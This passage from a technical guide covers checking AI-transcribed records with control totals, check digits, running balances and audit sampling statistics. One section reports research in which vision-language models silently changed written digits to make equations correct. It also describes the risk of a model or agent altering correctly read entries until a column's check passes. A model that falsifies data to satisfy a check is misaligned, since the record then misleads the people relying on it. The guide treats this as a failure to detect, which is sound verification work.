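- *K* be the sum of the printed values of only those rows that are in the record.

(A row that doesn't exist on the page counts in *K* at its recorded value.) Then

residual = *S* − *T′* = (*P* − *T*) + (*K* − *P*) + [(*S* − *K*) − (*T′* − *T*)]

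The first part is the source's own mistake, the second comes from missing or extra rows, and the third comes from misreadings. Suppose the delivery note wrongly gives the total as 137, and the record omits the masks and misreads the number of syringes as 57. The record adds up to 97, so the residual is −40. Of this, −10 comes from the supplier's mistake, −12 from the missing row and −18 from the misread number.

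A more accurate reader would reduce only the third part. In practice, the user sees −40 and has to go back to the page to find where it came from.

### What one sum can and cannot detect

If exactly one number in a column is wrong, whether an entry or the total, the residual can't be zero, because no other error can cancel it. A dropped row also leaves a nonzero residual, unless all of its values are zero.

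The size of the residual gives a clue to the cause. Misreading one digit changes a number by an amount with only one nonzero digit, such as 5, 30 or 200. Putting a number's digits in the wrong order changes it by a multiple of 9, as with 57 and 75, which differ by 18. In Zhou and Snyder's test, the book's own mistakes left 45 columns with residuals of two or more digits. Of these residuals, 36 had only one nonzero digit, compared with about four expected by chance, so most of the printers' mistakes were probably single wrong digits.

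Three kinds of error leave the sum unchanged.

Checking a column's total doesn't catch values entered in the wrong rows, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives the same total. One of two student typists in the study put 69 numbers in the correct column but the wrong row. One column had six numbers out of place and still passed the check because it added up to the printed total.

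Errors can cancel. If one entry is 30 too high and another is 30 too low, the residual is zero. This happens more easily when the numbers are small. In one minor candidate's column, which had a total of 2, the OCR program Tesseract entered two votes that belonged in another column, so the sum still matched the total.

If a candidate's entries and total all move to the next candidate's column, the entries still add up to the total, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the mistake. This happened during TableVision's development, when a thick printed line shifted the program's column boundaries. A limit on the width of such lines exposed the mistake.

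Having a total for every row as well as every column catches more of these errors. Swapping two different values in a column leaves the column's sum unchanged but changes both row sums. If a single entry is wrong, one row and one column fail, and the error is where they cross. Misread entries go unnoticed only if at least four are wrong, at the corners of a rectangle, by amounts that cancel in each row and column. Row totals still don't catch wrong names, because a whole column can move without changing any row's sum.

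In *Creating a Complete Workflow for Digitising Historical Census Documents*, Clausner, Hayes and colleagues used overlapping sums to find errors in the 1961 census of England and Wales, whose original computer files no longer exist. The number of people in an area should equal males plus females, and the figure for a district should equal the sum for the smaller areas inside it. Every value was in at least two such comparisons. A program raised a value's "disagreement score" each time a comparison failed, and the values with the highest scores went to a second OCR reading or to a person. Older OCR had read about 98% of the cells correctly, which would have left millions of wrong ones in the full census, so choosing which cells to check saved a lot of work. The comparisons also revealed mistakes in the original printouts, some of which had cut off numbers that didn't fit.

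### How a dropped row shows itself

When a record omits a row, each column's entries fall short of its stated total by the missing row's value, so the shortfalls together reproduce the row. TableVision describes an example from the 1894 returns for Delaware County, Iowa, where three columns were short by 38, 3 and 71 votes. Exactly those numbers appeared on the line for Union township, which an earlier extraction had mistaken for a heading. After TableVision restored the line, 10 of the county's 25 columns added up. The other 15 stayed out of the data because they had further problems.

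Scattered misreadings, by contrast, leave some column sums too high, others too low and many correct. But shortfalls across the columns don't prove that one row is missing, because two missing rows with the same combined values would leave the same shortfalls, as would some combinations of misreadings. TableVision therefore looks for a gap between the rows on the page and restores a line only if its numbers, read again from the image, match the shortfalls.

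Dropping a row of zeros doesn't change the total, so checking the sum won't reveal the omission. This may not matter in a vote count, but somebody may need to reorder an out-of-stock product that is missing from a stock record. A printed count of the lines would reveal the omission, unless the model had invented a line in its place.

### Errors in the columns that pass

Zhou and Snyder also calculate how many wrong values remain in accepted columns. Their formula uses three quantities:

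- *R* is the number of rows in the column.
- *θ* (theta) is the chance that any one cell is wrong.
- *κ* (kappa) is the chance that two errors in the same column cancel exactly.

A column with a single error always fails, so a wrong value can get through only with company. A column has *R*(*R* − 1)/2 pairs of cells. Each pair has a chance of *θ*² of containing two errors, and those errors cancel with chance *κ*. Each cancelling pair leaves two wrong cells in an accepted column, so the expected number of wrong cells is about *R*(*R* − 1)*κθ*². Dividing by the number of cells gives

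silent error rate ≈ (*R* − 1)*κθ*²

For the general elections in their test, Zhou and Snyder estimate that *θ* was 0.0011, or 1.1 faulty cells per thousand. The value of *κ* depends on the kinds of error. Suppose half of the errors are in the units and half in the tens, and every wrong digit is equally likely. Two errors then have a 50% chance of being in the same place and, if they are, a 7% chance of being equal and opposite, so *κ* is about 0.035. (Zhou and Snyder's own estimate, from the printers' mistakes, is 0.044.)

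| Rows in the column | Wrong cells per million, unchecked | Wrong cells per million, accepted columns | Chance that the column fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1,100 | about 2 | 5% |
| 700 | 1,100 | about 30 | 54% |

The failure rate in the last column is 1 − (1 − *θ*)^*R*, the chance that at least one cell is wrong. The figure of 30 is approximate, because the formula is less accurate for long columns. The exact limits for 700 rows are 14 and 64.

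Because the rate depends on the square of *θ*, a reader that makes half as many errors leaves only a quarter as many in the accepted columns. For the same reason, the check does little to make up for a bad reader. On the 1888 Iowa scans, the open-source readers got at most 71% of the digits right at their main settings. Across all the settings Zhou and Snyder tried, 23 of these readers' columns passed the check, and all of them were wrong. Sixteen of them matched a number that wasn't the column's printed total.

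The formula also assumes that errors occur independently and that values stay in their own rows. It gives no protection against a model that moves a run of values down by one row.

### Why shorter blocks are better

A long column fails often, and a failure says only that something is wrong somewhere among its rows. A short one fails less often and leaves fewer rows to search, but then there are more totals to check. If checking a total takes as much work as reviewing one cell, the work per cell for a block of *m* rows is about

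1/*m* + *θm*

The first term is the effort of checking one total for every *m* cells. The second is the chance that the block fails, in which case someone has to review all its cells. The sum is smallest when the terms are equal, at *m* = *θ*^(−1/2). With *θ* = 0.0011, that is about 30 rows.

| Rows per total | Units of work per 1,000 cells |
|---|---|
| 10 | 111 |
| 30 | 66 |
| 45 | 71 |
| 100 | 114 |
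| 700 | 539 |

Blocks of about 20 to 45 rows work about equally well, but shorter blocks are better when the error rate is higher. The best length is about 14 rows at the rate Zhou and Snyder estimate for a 1924 primary election, which is 5 faulty cells per thousand.

Using two levels of totals reduces the work further. With a subtotal every 10 rows and a total every 100, a reviewer checks the subtotals only when the total fails, which cuts the work to 31 units per 1,000 cells. Blocks of 30 rows save the most work, but shorter blocks always leave fewer silent errors and also catch values that have moved from one block to another.

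An archive can use only the sums its books contain. Some registers have subtotals for towns within a county, and a program that checks only the county total wastes them. An office that designs its own forms can add a subtotal every 30 lines.

### Filling a gap from the total

Filling in an illegible entry by subtracting the others from the total can carry an error from another entry into the new value. Suppose the masks on the delivery note are unreadable, and the model has misread the syringes as 57. The calculation gives 127 − 40 − 57 = 30 masks. The record now adds up, but it has two wrong values instead of one wrong value and a visible gap.

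The filled-in value makes the residual zero whatever the other entries are, so the sum can no longer be used to detect errors in them. Zhou and Snyder calculate that a column repaired this way has nearly twice the error rate of an unchecked one, because almost every misreading elsewhere also makes the repaired cell wrong.

One cell in the 1916 returns for Polk County, Iowa, was destroyed. The other 75 entries added up to 12,354 and the printed total was 12,621, so the missing number should have been 267. TableVision left the cell empty instead of filling in 267. At the error rate from the Wisconsin elections, there was about an 8% chance that another entry was wrong, which would have made 267 wrong too.

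That also means 267 was probably right. Someone who needs a best guess could reasonably use it, provided the record marks the number as calculated and the column as unchecked. Guessing from other columns worked much less well. When an early version of TableVision filled gaps with the votes for another candidate of the same party, the number of columns that added up in one volume fell from 771 to 534.

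A residual can still help a person locate an error. If a column's sum is 20 too high, the tens digits are worth rechecking, but the correction has to come from the page. Even Zhou and Snyder found this rule hard to follow strictly. Two cells in the answer key for the 1888 scans have values based on the printed total and the neighbouring columns, even though the printed marks looked more like the model's readings.

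An office also needs a rule for data that fail the check. The US Congress's audit agency describes one in its manual for auditing federal computer systems (GAO, 2026). Under this rule, the system holds the rejected data until someone finds the cause and enters a correction. Only authorised staff can override the check, and the system logs each override.

### The Wisconsin test

Zhou and Snyder tested TableVision on 2,201 columns from five Wisconsin Blue Books, the state's official almanacs, covering elections between 1924 and 1960. Each column had one of three outcomes:

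| Outcome | Meaning | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The entries add up to the printed total | 2,042 (92.8%) |
| Flagged | Two readers confirmed every entry, but the column doesn't add up | 118 (5.4%) |
| Withheld | The column has an unread or disputed entry, or an unexplained residual | 41 (1.9%) |

Official county returns were available for 934 of the accepted columns, and the sums matched in 933. The exception was a column for a candidate in Rock County in 1960, which summed to 20,690 votes, while the official return gave 20,890. Either two errors cancelled or the book itself differed from the official count.

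This is strong evidence that an accepted column has the right sum. It is weaker evidence about the individual entries, because errors that cancel out and votes entered in the wrong row would also give the right sum. The official figures covered only the two main candidates and left out the 1924 primary, where the book's arithmetic was worst.

When a column doesn't add up, the mistake is usually in an entry rather than the total. If a column has 24 entries and a total, and all 25 numbers are equally likely to be misprinted, the odds are 24 to 1 that the mistake is in an entry. The official returns covered 35 of the flagged columns, and the printed total was right in all 35.

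Longer columns failed more often, as the formula predicts. In the general elections, none of the 72 columns with 15 rows or fewer failed, but of the 24 Milwaukee County columns, which have hundreds of rows each, 58% failed. Withholding whole columns can therefore remove a lot of data. In 1954, the accepted and flagged columns for candidate Proxmire covered 68 of 71 counties but only 65% of his votes, so adding them up would greatly understate his statewide total.

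The test can't show which version of Claude would do best, because the surviving files don't fully record the models and prompts. It also doesn't cover handwriting, curved pages or tables without totals.

### Sources without a total

Many sources have some other internal rule that a program can check. One example is a *check digit*, an extra digit at the end of a code that is calculated from the others. In eight-digit product bar codes, the program multiplies the first seven digits alternately by 3 and 1 and adds the results, and the check digit brings the sum up to a multiple of 10. For 5012345, the sum is 15 + 0 + 3 + 2 + 9 + 4 + 15 = 48, so the check digit is 2 and the full code is 50123452. If a model reads the 3 as an 8, the sum including the check digit is 65, which isn't a multiple of 10, so the code fails the check.

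This method catches any error in a single digit. Because the multipliers alternate, it also catches most swaps of neighbouring digits, which a plain sum would miss. It misses swaps of digits that differ by 5, such as 1 and 6. A random code has a one in ten chance of passing, and a genuine code in the wrong row always passes.

*Serial numbers* are better for finding omissions. If a record has invoices 1041, 1042 and 1044, a program can report that 1043 is missing. Somebody then has to check the original documents, because the office may have cancelled that invoice. A record that stops early has no gap, so the program also needs to know the last number. A repeated number may mean that the model copied an entry twice. But a model can also invent an invoice 1043 to complete the sequence, and then the program won't find the omission.

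In a stock ledger, opening stock plus receipts minus issues should equal closing stock, called the *balance*. If the ledger gives the balance after every line, each line has its own control total.

| Line | Received | Issued | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | | | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | | 70 |
| 2 | | 12 | 58 |
| 3 | | 8 | 50 |

Different errors leave different patterns. If the model reads the 12 as 17, only line 2 fails. If it reads the balance of 58 as 53, lines 2 and 3 both fail. If it drops line 2, the next line is off by 12, the amount of the missing issue. A dropped line with equal receipts and issues would leave no sign. When the closing figure comes from a count of the shelves instead of the ledger, a difference may come from theft, breakage or an unrecorded delivery rather than an error in the record.

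*Date order* is the weakest of these checks. If three log entries have the dates 3, 9 and 14 March, misreading the 9 as 19 breaks the order, but misreading it as 6 doesn't. Order can still expose a wrong number that looks clean, as when David Kriesel noticed an 85 out of sequence in a Xerox copy.

| Check | Fabrication | Omission | Substitution | Misfiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column total | Yes, unless the value is zero or another error cancels it | Same | Same | Only if a value leaves its column |
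| Check digit | Nine in ten random codes | No | Any single wrong digit in the code | No |
| Serial numbers | Duplicates and numbers out of range | Gaps within the sequence | Some wrong serial numbers | No |
| Running balance | Yes, unless the entry leaves stock unchanged | Same | Wrong quantities and balances | Most quantities in the wrong line or column |
| Date order | Only if the date is out of order | No | Only if the date is out of order | Some rows in the wrong place |

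None of these rules checks a name or a description. A ledger can balance to the last box with the gloves recorded as masks.

### When the model can see the total

A control total is useful because it is separate evidence about the entries. If a VLM reads the total and the entries together, it could change an entry to make the column add up, and the check would pass because of that error.

Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, found this behaviour with single equations. They assembled false equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533, from samples of real handwriting and told VLMs to transcribe them. Some models wrote the correct answer, 333, instead. In 9,000 readings of false equations, ten open models replaced the written digit with the arithmetically correct one 431 times. Ordinary misreadings would have produced about 42 such cases. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Luna made 31 of these changes,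 compared with 4 expected from misreadings, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11, compared with 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10, compared with 2.9, which is too few to rule out chance.

When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked for only the one digit, the models often read it as written, but then changed the same digit when transcribing the whole equation, so an inability to read the digit doesn't explain the result. The risk may be lower with printed or typed sources, since the models changed at most 0.7% of the equations they received as typed text.

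A column of 45 entries is also much harder to add up than one equation, and TableVision's results suggest that models don't routinely alter columns to make them add up. On the 1888 scans, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the entries and the totals in one response. Its transcriptions of eight columns that added up on the page contained a misreading, and all eight failed the check. However, another Claude model read the pages for the answer key, which Zhou and Snyder checked against the same totals. If both models had changed the same entry to make its column add up, the change would have gone unnoticed.

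The safest method is to crop the total out of the image before the model reads the entries, have the model read the total in a separate call, and add the entries with a program. It is risky to tell the model to "make sure the column adds up" or to let an agent revise a record until the check passes, because the model can make the sum match by changing any entry, even one it read correctly. A user can test whether the total influences the entries by editing the printed total in a few images and running the model again. If the entries change along with the total, the model is using the total to fill them in.

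## Sampling in both directions and estimating what is missing

A control total can't be used to check names, and many sources have no total. In either case, someone has to compare part of the record with the source and use the result to estimate the errors in the rest. In the invented stockroom, 20 of the record's 970 entries are fabricated, and 50 of the 1,000 items have no entry. An auditor starts out knowing only that the record has 970 entries.

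### Existence and completeness

Financial auditors have the same problem with stock counts. AICPA's *Audit of Inventories* (1986), a joint study by the American and Canadian accountants' institutes, separates two claims that a company makes about its stock: *existence*, that all the recorded stock exists, and *completeness*, that all the stock is recorded. A fabrication makes the existence claim false, and an omission the completeness claim.

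Auditors test existence by checking from record to source, and completeness by checking from source to record. A UK and Irish standard that applied until 2016 gives both as examples of test counts. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces the standard.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, has auditors look for omissions by sampling from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. Its inventory standard, *AS 2510*, requires auditors to always make or observe some physical counts, because testing the accounting records alone is never enough to establish quantities.

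Suppose the stockroom's auditor makes 300 random draws in each direction.

| Direction | What counts as an error | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Record to source | An entry with no item on the shelves | 300 × 20/970 ≈ 6 |
| Source to record | An item with no entry in the record | 300 × 50/1,000 = 15 |

Together the two results give an estimate of the whole stock. If 2% of the sampled entries are fabricated, about 951 of the 970 entries are real. If 5% of the sampled items have no entry, those 951 are 95% of the stock, so the stockroom holds about 951/0.95 = 1,001 items and the record omits about 50. Nobody has had to count the whole room. (The calculation treats a second entry for the same item as a fabrication.)

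Correcting the errors in the sample leaves those in the rest of the record. If the auditor fixes the 6 fabrications and 15 omissions in the sample, 14 fabrications and 35 omissions remain. The AICPA warns auditors about this and recommends more counts to find the source of the errors, then recounts, perhaps of a single area or one team's work.

### Drawing items without the model's help

To draw 300 items from the shelves, the auditor needs a list of what is there, and the VLM's record is the one list that can't serve. A second model's list doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves out whatever both models missed. The way around this is to draw places instead of items:

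1. Divide the whole source into numbered regions.
2. Draw regions at random.
3. Have a person write down everything in each chosen region, without looking at the record.
4. Compare that list with the record's entries for the same region.

| Source | Regions | An item on a boundary belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Stockroom | Shelf bays on the floor plan | The bay with its left edge |
| Scanned register | Horizontal strips of each page | The strip with the top of its first line |
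| Log made from video | Ten-minute slots | The slot in which the event began |

The boundary rule prevents an item from having two chances of selection. Empty regions remain eligible for selection because a model can invent entries for a blank page. Listing every item in a region also lets the auditor check both directions at once, because any entry that the record places there without a matching item is either fabricated or misplaced.

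Choosing one item from each region distorts the sample. When the auditor draws a bay that holds a single item, that item is certain to be chosen, but when the bay holds 50 items, each has a 2% chance. The auditor should either take every item in the bay or use weights to correct for the unequal chances.

The regions have to cover places the camera missed, so the floor plan is a better starting point than the photographs. The AICPA advises auditors to know every location where a company keeps stock. It also advises them to check for empty containers and "hollow squares" (gaps hidden inside stacks of boxes), which a photograph of the front of the stack doesn't show.

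If ten boxes leave the stockroom between the photograph and the audit, they will look like ten fabrications. In an ordinary stock count, the auditor notes the numbers of the last receiving and shipping tickets before the cutoff, so that later movements don't count as errors. The auditor can do the same for a record made from photographs.

### No errors in n checks

Suppose each field has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the auditor checks *n* random fields. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean sample doesn't prove that *p* is zero, but it does make high values of *p* implausible. The 95% upper limit is the value at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

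(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report on more than 30 operations without complications. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and uses the same equation to choose the size of a study in advance. The constant changes with the confidence level, and at 99% the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

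To show that a record's error rate is below 0.14%, the pooled rate for double entry, an auditor needs to check about 2,140 fields (3/0.0014) and find no errors.

A good record can easily fail that test. If the true rate is 0.07%, half the limit, 2,140 random fields have only a 22% chance of being clean. Larger samples that allow a few errors are fairer to good records and just as strict with bad ones:

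| Errors allowed | Fields to check | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,140 | 22% |
| 1 | 3,390 | 31% |
| 2 | 4,500 | 39% |
| 3 | 5,540 | 46% |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for no errors, finds one, and keeps checking more fields until the result looks acceptable will approve too many bad records.

### An interval when there are errors

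When the sample contains errors, the usual exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which applies the same reasoning at both ends. For *x* errors in *n* fields, the lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more errors would occur in only 2.5% of samples. The upper limit is the rate at which *x* or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. A spreadsheet can calculate both:

lower = BETA.INV(0.025, *x*, *n* − *x* + 1)

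upper = BETA.INV(0.975, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

| Stockroom check | Errors in 300 draws | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entries | 6 | 2.0% | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| Items with no entry | 15 | 5.0% | 2.8% to 8.1% |

So after 600 checks the auditor still can't say whether the record omits 30 items or 80. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many draws. (The method assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. Here it is almost a third, so the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller.)

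Some draws have no clear result because a label is illegible or a page is missing. Leaving these out can make the record look more accurate than it is, since a model is probably more likely to fail on a page that a person can't read either. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor first counts every unchecked item as wrong. If the conclusion stays the same, the auditor doesn't need to pursue those items. If it changes, the auditor has to look for other evidence. With 6 errors and 9 illegible labels in 300 draws, the error rate in the sample is between 2% and 5%.

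### Twenty fields from one sheet

These formulas assume that each field is drawn independently, but auditors often pull a sheet and check every field on it. VLM failures cluster on a few pages, so fields on the same sheet tend to be right or wrong together, and 20 fields from one sheet provide less information than 20 from different sheets.

The loss depends on the correlation *ρ* between errors on the same sheet. Suppose a sheet has *m* fields and each field's error indicator (1 if wrong, 0 if right) has variance *σ*². The variance of the number of errors on the sheet is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*² each:

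*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*² = *mσ*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. With 20 fields per sheet and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the variance is 4.8 times what it would be for independent fields.

Because errors on the same sheet are correlated, 2,140 clean fields from 107 full sheets give only as much information as about 450 independent ones. This raises the upper limit on the rate from 0.14% to roughly 0.7%. To show a rate below 0.14%, the auditor would need about 10,300 clean fields from more than 500 sheets. A clean sample gives no information about the correlation, so the auditor has to take it from earlier audits or assume a cautious value.

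Clustering had a large effect in the hospital audit by Garza and colleagues. When they treated all filled-in fields as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate was 2.81% to 3.30%. Allowing for clustering made the interval about three times as wide, from 2.21% to 3.74%. The 18,843 fields therefore gave about as much precision as roughly 2,000 independent ones.

The remedy is to check fewer fields on more sheets, though fetching a sheet also takes time. If fetching a sheet costs as much as checking *c* fields, the most efficient number of fields per sheet is

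*m* = √[*c* × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*]

When fetching a scan takes as much work as checking 10 fields (*c* = 10) and the correlation is 0.2, the best number of fields to check per scan is √40, or about six. For scans that open with a click, *c* may be close to 1, which lowers the best number to about two.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

An office that receives new records every day may care more about whether to accept each batch than about its precise error rate. Factories have long made this decision about deliveries of parts. In the plans that *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes, the buyer checks *n* items from a batch and accepts the batch if at most *c* of them are faulty. A good plan protects the buyer by rejecting most bad batches and the supplier by accepting most good ones.

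A sampling plan's *operating characteristic curve* gives the chance that the plan accepts a batch at each true error rate. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, uses the example of a plan that checks 52 items and accepts the batch if at most 3 are faulty. The table compares that plan with two stricter ones.

| Fields wrong in the batch | Accepted by 52 checks, up to 3 errors | Accepted by 300 checks, no errors | Accepted by 590 checks, up to 6 errors |
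|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost 100% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | almost 100% | 22% | 97% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 5% | 62% |
| 2% | 98% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 74% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The 52-check plan would be nearly useless for records, because it accepts three out of four batches with 5% of the fields wrong. Requiring 300 sampled fields with no errors stops bad batches, but it also rejects a quarter of batches with only one error per thousand fields. An office has to check nearly 600 fields to distinguish a batch with 0.5% of its fields wrong from one with 2% wrong fairly reliably, and more if the fields come from only a few sheets.

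A batch should contain one kind of document, read by one version of one model with the same instructions. If it mixes typed and handwritten invoices, it can pass because the typed ones have few errors, even when the handwritten ones have many. The office should also decide beforehand what happens after a rejection. A person could check the whole batch, or a different model could read it again. The office should not draw another sample from the unchanged batch, because a batch with a 5% chance of passing one draw has about a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten.

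### Checking some entries more heavily

Recording the wrong quantity of morphine matters more than recording the wrong quantity of paper cups. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one so large that an error in it alone could distort the accounts. They can divide the rest into groups of similar items and sample each group separately.

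An auditor of VLM records can form the groups by cost and by doubt. Suppose 70 of the stockroom's 970 entries are expensive, and two models disagree about 200 of the others. The auditor checks all the expensive entries and 100 from each of the other groups. The numbers of fabrications here are invented:

| Group | Entries | Checked | Fabrications found | Weight | Estimated fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
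| Expensive | 70 | 70 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Models disagree | 200 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 700 | 100 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 970 | 270 | 9 | | 20 |

Each checked entry's weight is the number of entries it represents, or one divided by its chance of selection. The weighted error rate is 20/970, or 2.1%. The unweighted rate, 9/270 or 3.3%, is too high because the auditor deliberately looked where errors were likely.

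The ordinary group needs its 100 checks even though they find only one error. If the auditor skipped the group, its entries would have no chance of selection. Weighting could not correct for that, and the estimate would omit the seven fabrications there. The PCAOB's standard accordingly requires every item in the population to have an opportunity to be selected. The drawback is that the estimate depends heavily on a few finds. If the checks had found two fabrications in the ordinary group instead of one, the estimated total would have been 27.

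Dividing the record into groups doesn't help with omissions, because a missing item has no entry to group. The auditor can instead sample more shelf bays from areas where omissions are likely, such as deep shelves and poorly lit corners, and weight those bays in the same way.

How the auditor picks entries within a group also matters. In an example in the PCAOB's standard, the auditor takes every twentieth item. That is usually harmless, but on sheets with 20 lines it would select the same line on every sheet. If that were the first line, the sample would miss all the rows a model drops at the bottom of a page.

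### Keeping the sample unpredictable

People who know which entries an auditor will check can make those entries more accurate than the rest. A warehouse might tidy the bays that are due for inspection. A company that sells conversions might read the audited pages with a more expensive model or have a person correct them. The sample would then have a lower error rate than the record as a whole.

The AICPA recommends that, as far as possible, the client not know which items the auditor tests. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* calls for some unpredictability from year to year, such as unannounced tests, changes of location, and checks of amounts normally too small to attract attention. If a supplier learns that nobody checks invoices below £1,000, any false invoices are likely to be just under that amount.

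In the hospital study by Garza and colleagues, the coordinating centre drew the random cases only after the site had entered its data. But staff could predict the first check, because it covered each site's first three cases.

A simple procedure is to save a copy of the VLM record that nobody can change, then draw the sample. If the parties don't trust each other, they can agree on a sampling program in advance and seed it with a number that none of them controls, such as the result of the next public lottery. Anyone can then rerun the program to confirm that the auditor didn't choose convenient entries.

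### Omissions by two readers

Suppose an office has two independent records of the stockroom and no time to list whole bays. The overlap between the records helps estimate how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

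An auditor first removes the fabrications from both lists by looking for each entry on the shelves. Suppose that leaves 950 real items on the first list and 940 on the second, with 900 on both. Of the 940 items that the second reader found, the first reader also found 900, or 95.7%. If the first reader was equally good at finding all items, the 950 on its list are 95.7% of the stock. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ items on the lists and *m* on both,

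estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 950 × 940 / 900 ≈ 992

The two lists together contain 950 + 940 − 900 = 990 different items, so the estimate implies that about 2 items are on neither list. But the stockroom holds 1,000 items, so the true number is 10.

The estimate is too low because some items are harder to see than others. Suppose 36 items are at the back of deep shelves and each reader misses half of them.

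| | Items | Missed by reader 1 | Missed by reader 2 | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the back | 36 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Elsewhere | 964 | 32 | 42 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The readers' mistakes are independent within each row but not over the whole stockroom, because an item that one reader missed is more likely to be at the back, where the other reader also does badly. The items on both lists are mostly the easy ones, so they make each reader look more thorough than it is.

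The size of the bias follows from the formula. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the readers' average chances of finding an item, and let *C* be the covariance between their successes. The expected share of items on both lists is then *p*₁*p*₂ + *C*, so the estimate comes out at about

true total × *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁*p*₂ + *C*)

Here *p*₁*p*₂ is 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893 and *C* is 0.007, which gives 992. This covariance corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.14 between the readers' misses, lower than many of the error correlations between models on text questions. Even so, the true number of entries missed by both readers is more than four times the estimated number.

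Applying the formula to each group separately removes the bias in this example. At the back, each reader found 18 items and 9 were on both lists, so the estimate is 18 × 18/9 = 36, the true count. Elsewhere, the estimate is 932 × 922/891, or about 964. This works only if the groups capture the real differences in difficulty. If another box completely hides an item, neither reader can find it, and no calculation from their lists can account for it.

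Other faults push the estimate upwards. If each list still had 20 fabrications that weren't in the other, the estimate would be 970 × 960/900, or about 1,035. Failed matches also raise it. If the comparing program missed 9 of the 900 shared items because their names differed slightly, the overlap would be 891 and the estimate 1,002, which is almost exactly right only because two mistakes happen to cancel.

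When both readers are models looking at the same photographs, the most likely problem is that the same items are hard for both, so the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to search the shelves, though a search may still be worthwhile when the estimate is low.

### Correcting totals and averages

People often use a record to calculate a total or an average, and an audit can correct that figure without correcting every entry. In a simple example from the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000 would project an overstatement of $60,000 for all the items.

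The same reasoning gives a corrected average. Suppose a record made from a million invoices has an average amount of £212. An auditor reads 400 random invoices and finds that the true amounts are £3 higher on average than the recorded ones. The corrected average is £215:

corrected average = average of all recorded values + average of (true value − recorded value) in the audit

Survey researchers call this a difference estimator. When an AI model produces the recorded values, statisticians call it *prediction-powered inference*. Its more general versions also correct regression coefficients and other statistics.

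Using the record with the audit gives a far more precise estimate than the audit alone. Suppose the amounts have a standard deviation of £200 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of £30. With 400 audited invoices, the average audited amount has a standard error of £200/√400 = £10, while the corrected average has a standard error of £30/√400 = £1.50. Without the record, an auditor would have to read more than 17,000 invoices to get a standard error that small.

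If the model is so inaccurate that its errors vary more than the amounts, adding the record makes the estimate worse. A refinement multiplies the recorded values by a factor *λ* (lambda) in both parts of the formula and estimates the best *λ* from the audit. The estimate uses the record fully when *λ* is near 1 and ignores it when *λ* is 0. The method therefore doesn't need an accurate model, but it needs a random sample and correct values from the checkers. If the checkers make the same mistakes as the model, the correction won't remove them.

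Sampling has a serious weakness in that it can miss rare, large errors. Suppose the whole £3 gap came from one invoice in a thousand on which the model dropped a digit and recorded £3,000 too little. A sample of 400 would have a 67% chance of containing no such invoice. The audit would then find no bias, and the calculated standard error would be far too small. Checking the largest recorded amounts wouldn't help, because dropping a digit makes a large invoice look small. A sum or a second reading is more likely to expose these errors.

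An average correction can also be wrong for part of the record. If a fifth of the invoices are handwritten and the model understates those by £15, while the typed ones are right, the average correction is £3. Adding £3 to each group's average would make the typed group £3 too high and leave the handwritten group £12 too low. A researcher who wants to compare the groups needs enough audited invoices from each.

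A missing entry has no recorded value to compare with the true one, so to account for omissions, the auditor can sample regions instead of entries. If the stockroom has 100 bays, the record averages 9.7 entries per bay. Suppose the auditor counts the items in 25 random bays and finds an average of 0.3 more items than entries per bay. The corrected estimate is 10 items per bay, or 1,000 in all. This corrects the total but doesn't identify the 50 missing items, and fabrications still cancel omissions in the difference.

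### When the model changes

An audit describes the system that produced the record. In financial auditing, some checks are carried out automatically by software and aren't subject to human fatigue or carelessness. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, an auditor can rely on an earlier test of such a check after verifying that the check hasn't changed since and that the company's controls over its computer systems are effective. The auditor still has to repeat the test after a while. If there has been a significant change during the audit period, the PCAOB's rules on responding to risk call for new evidence.

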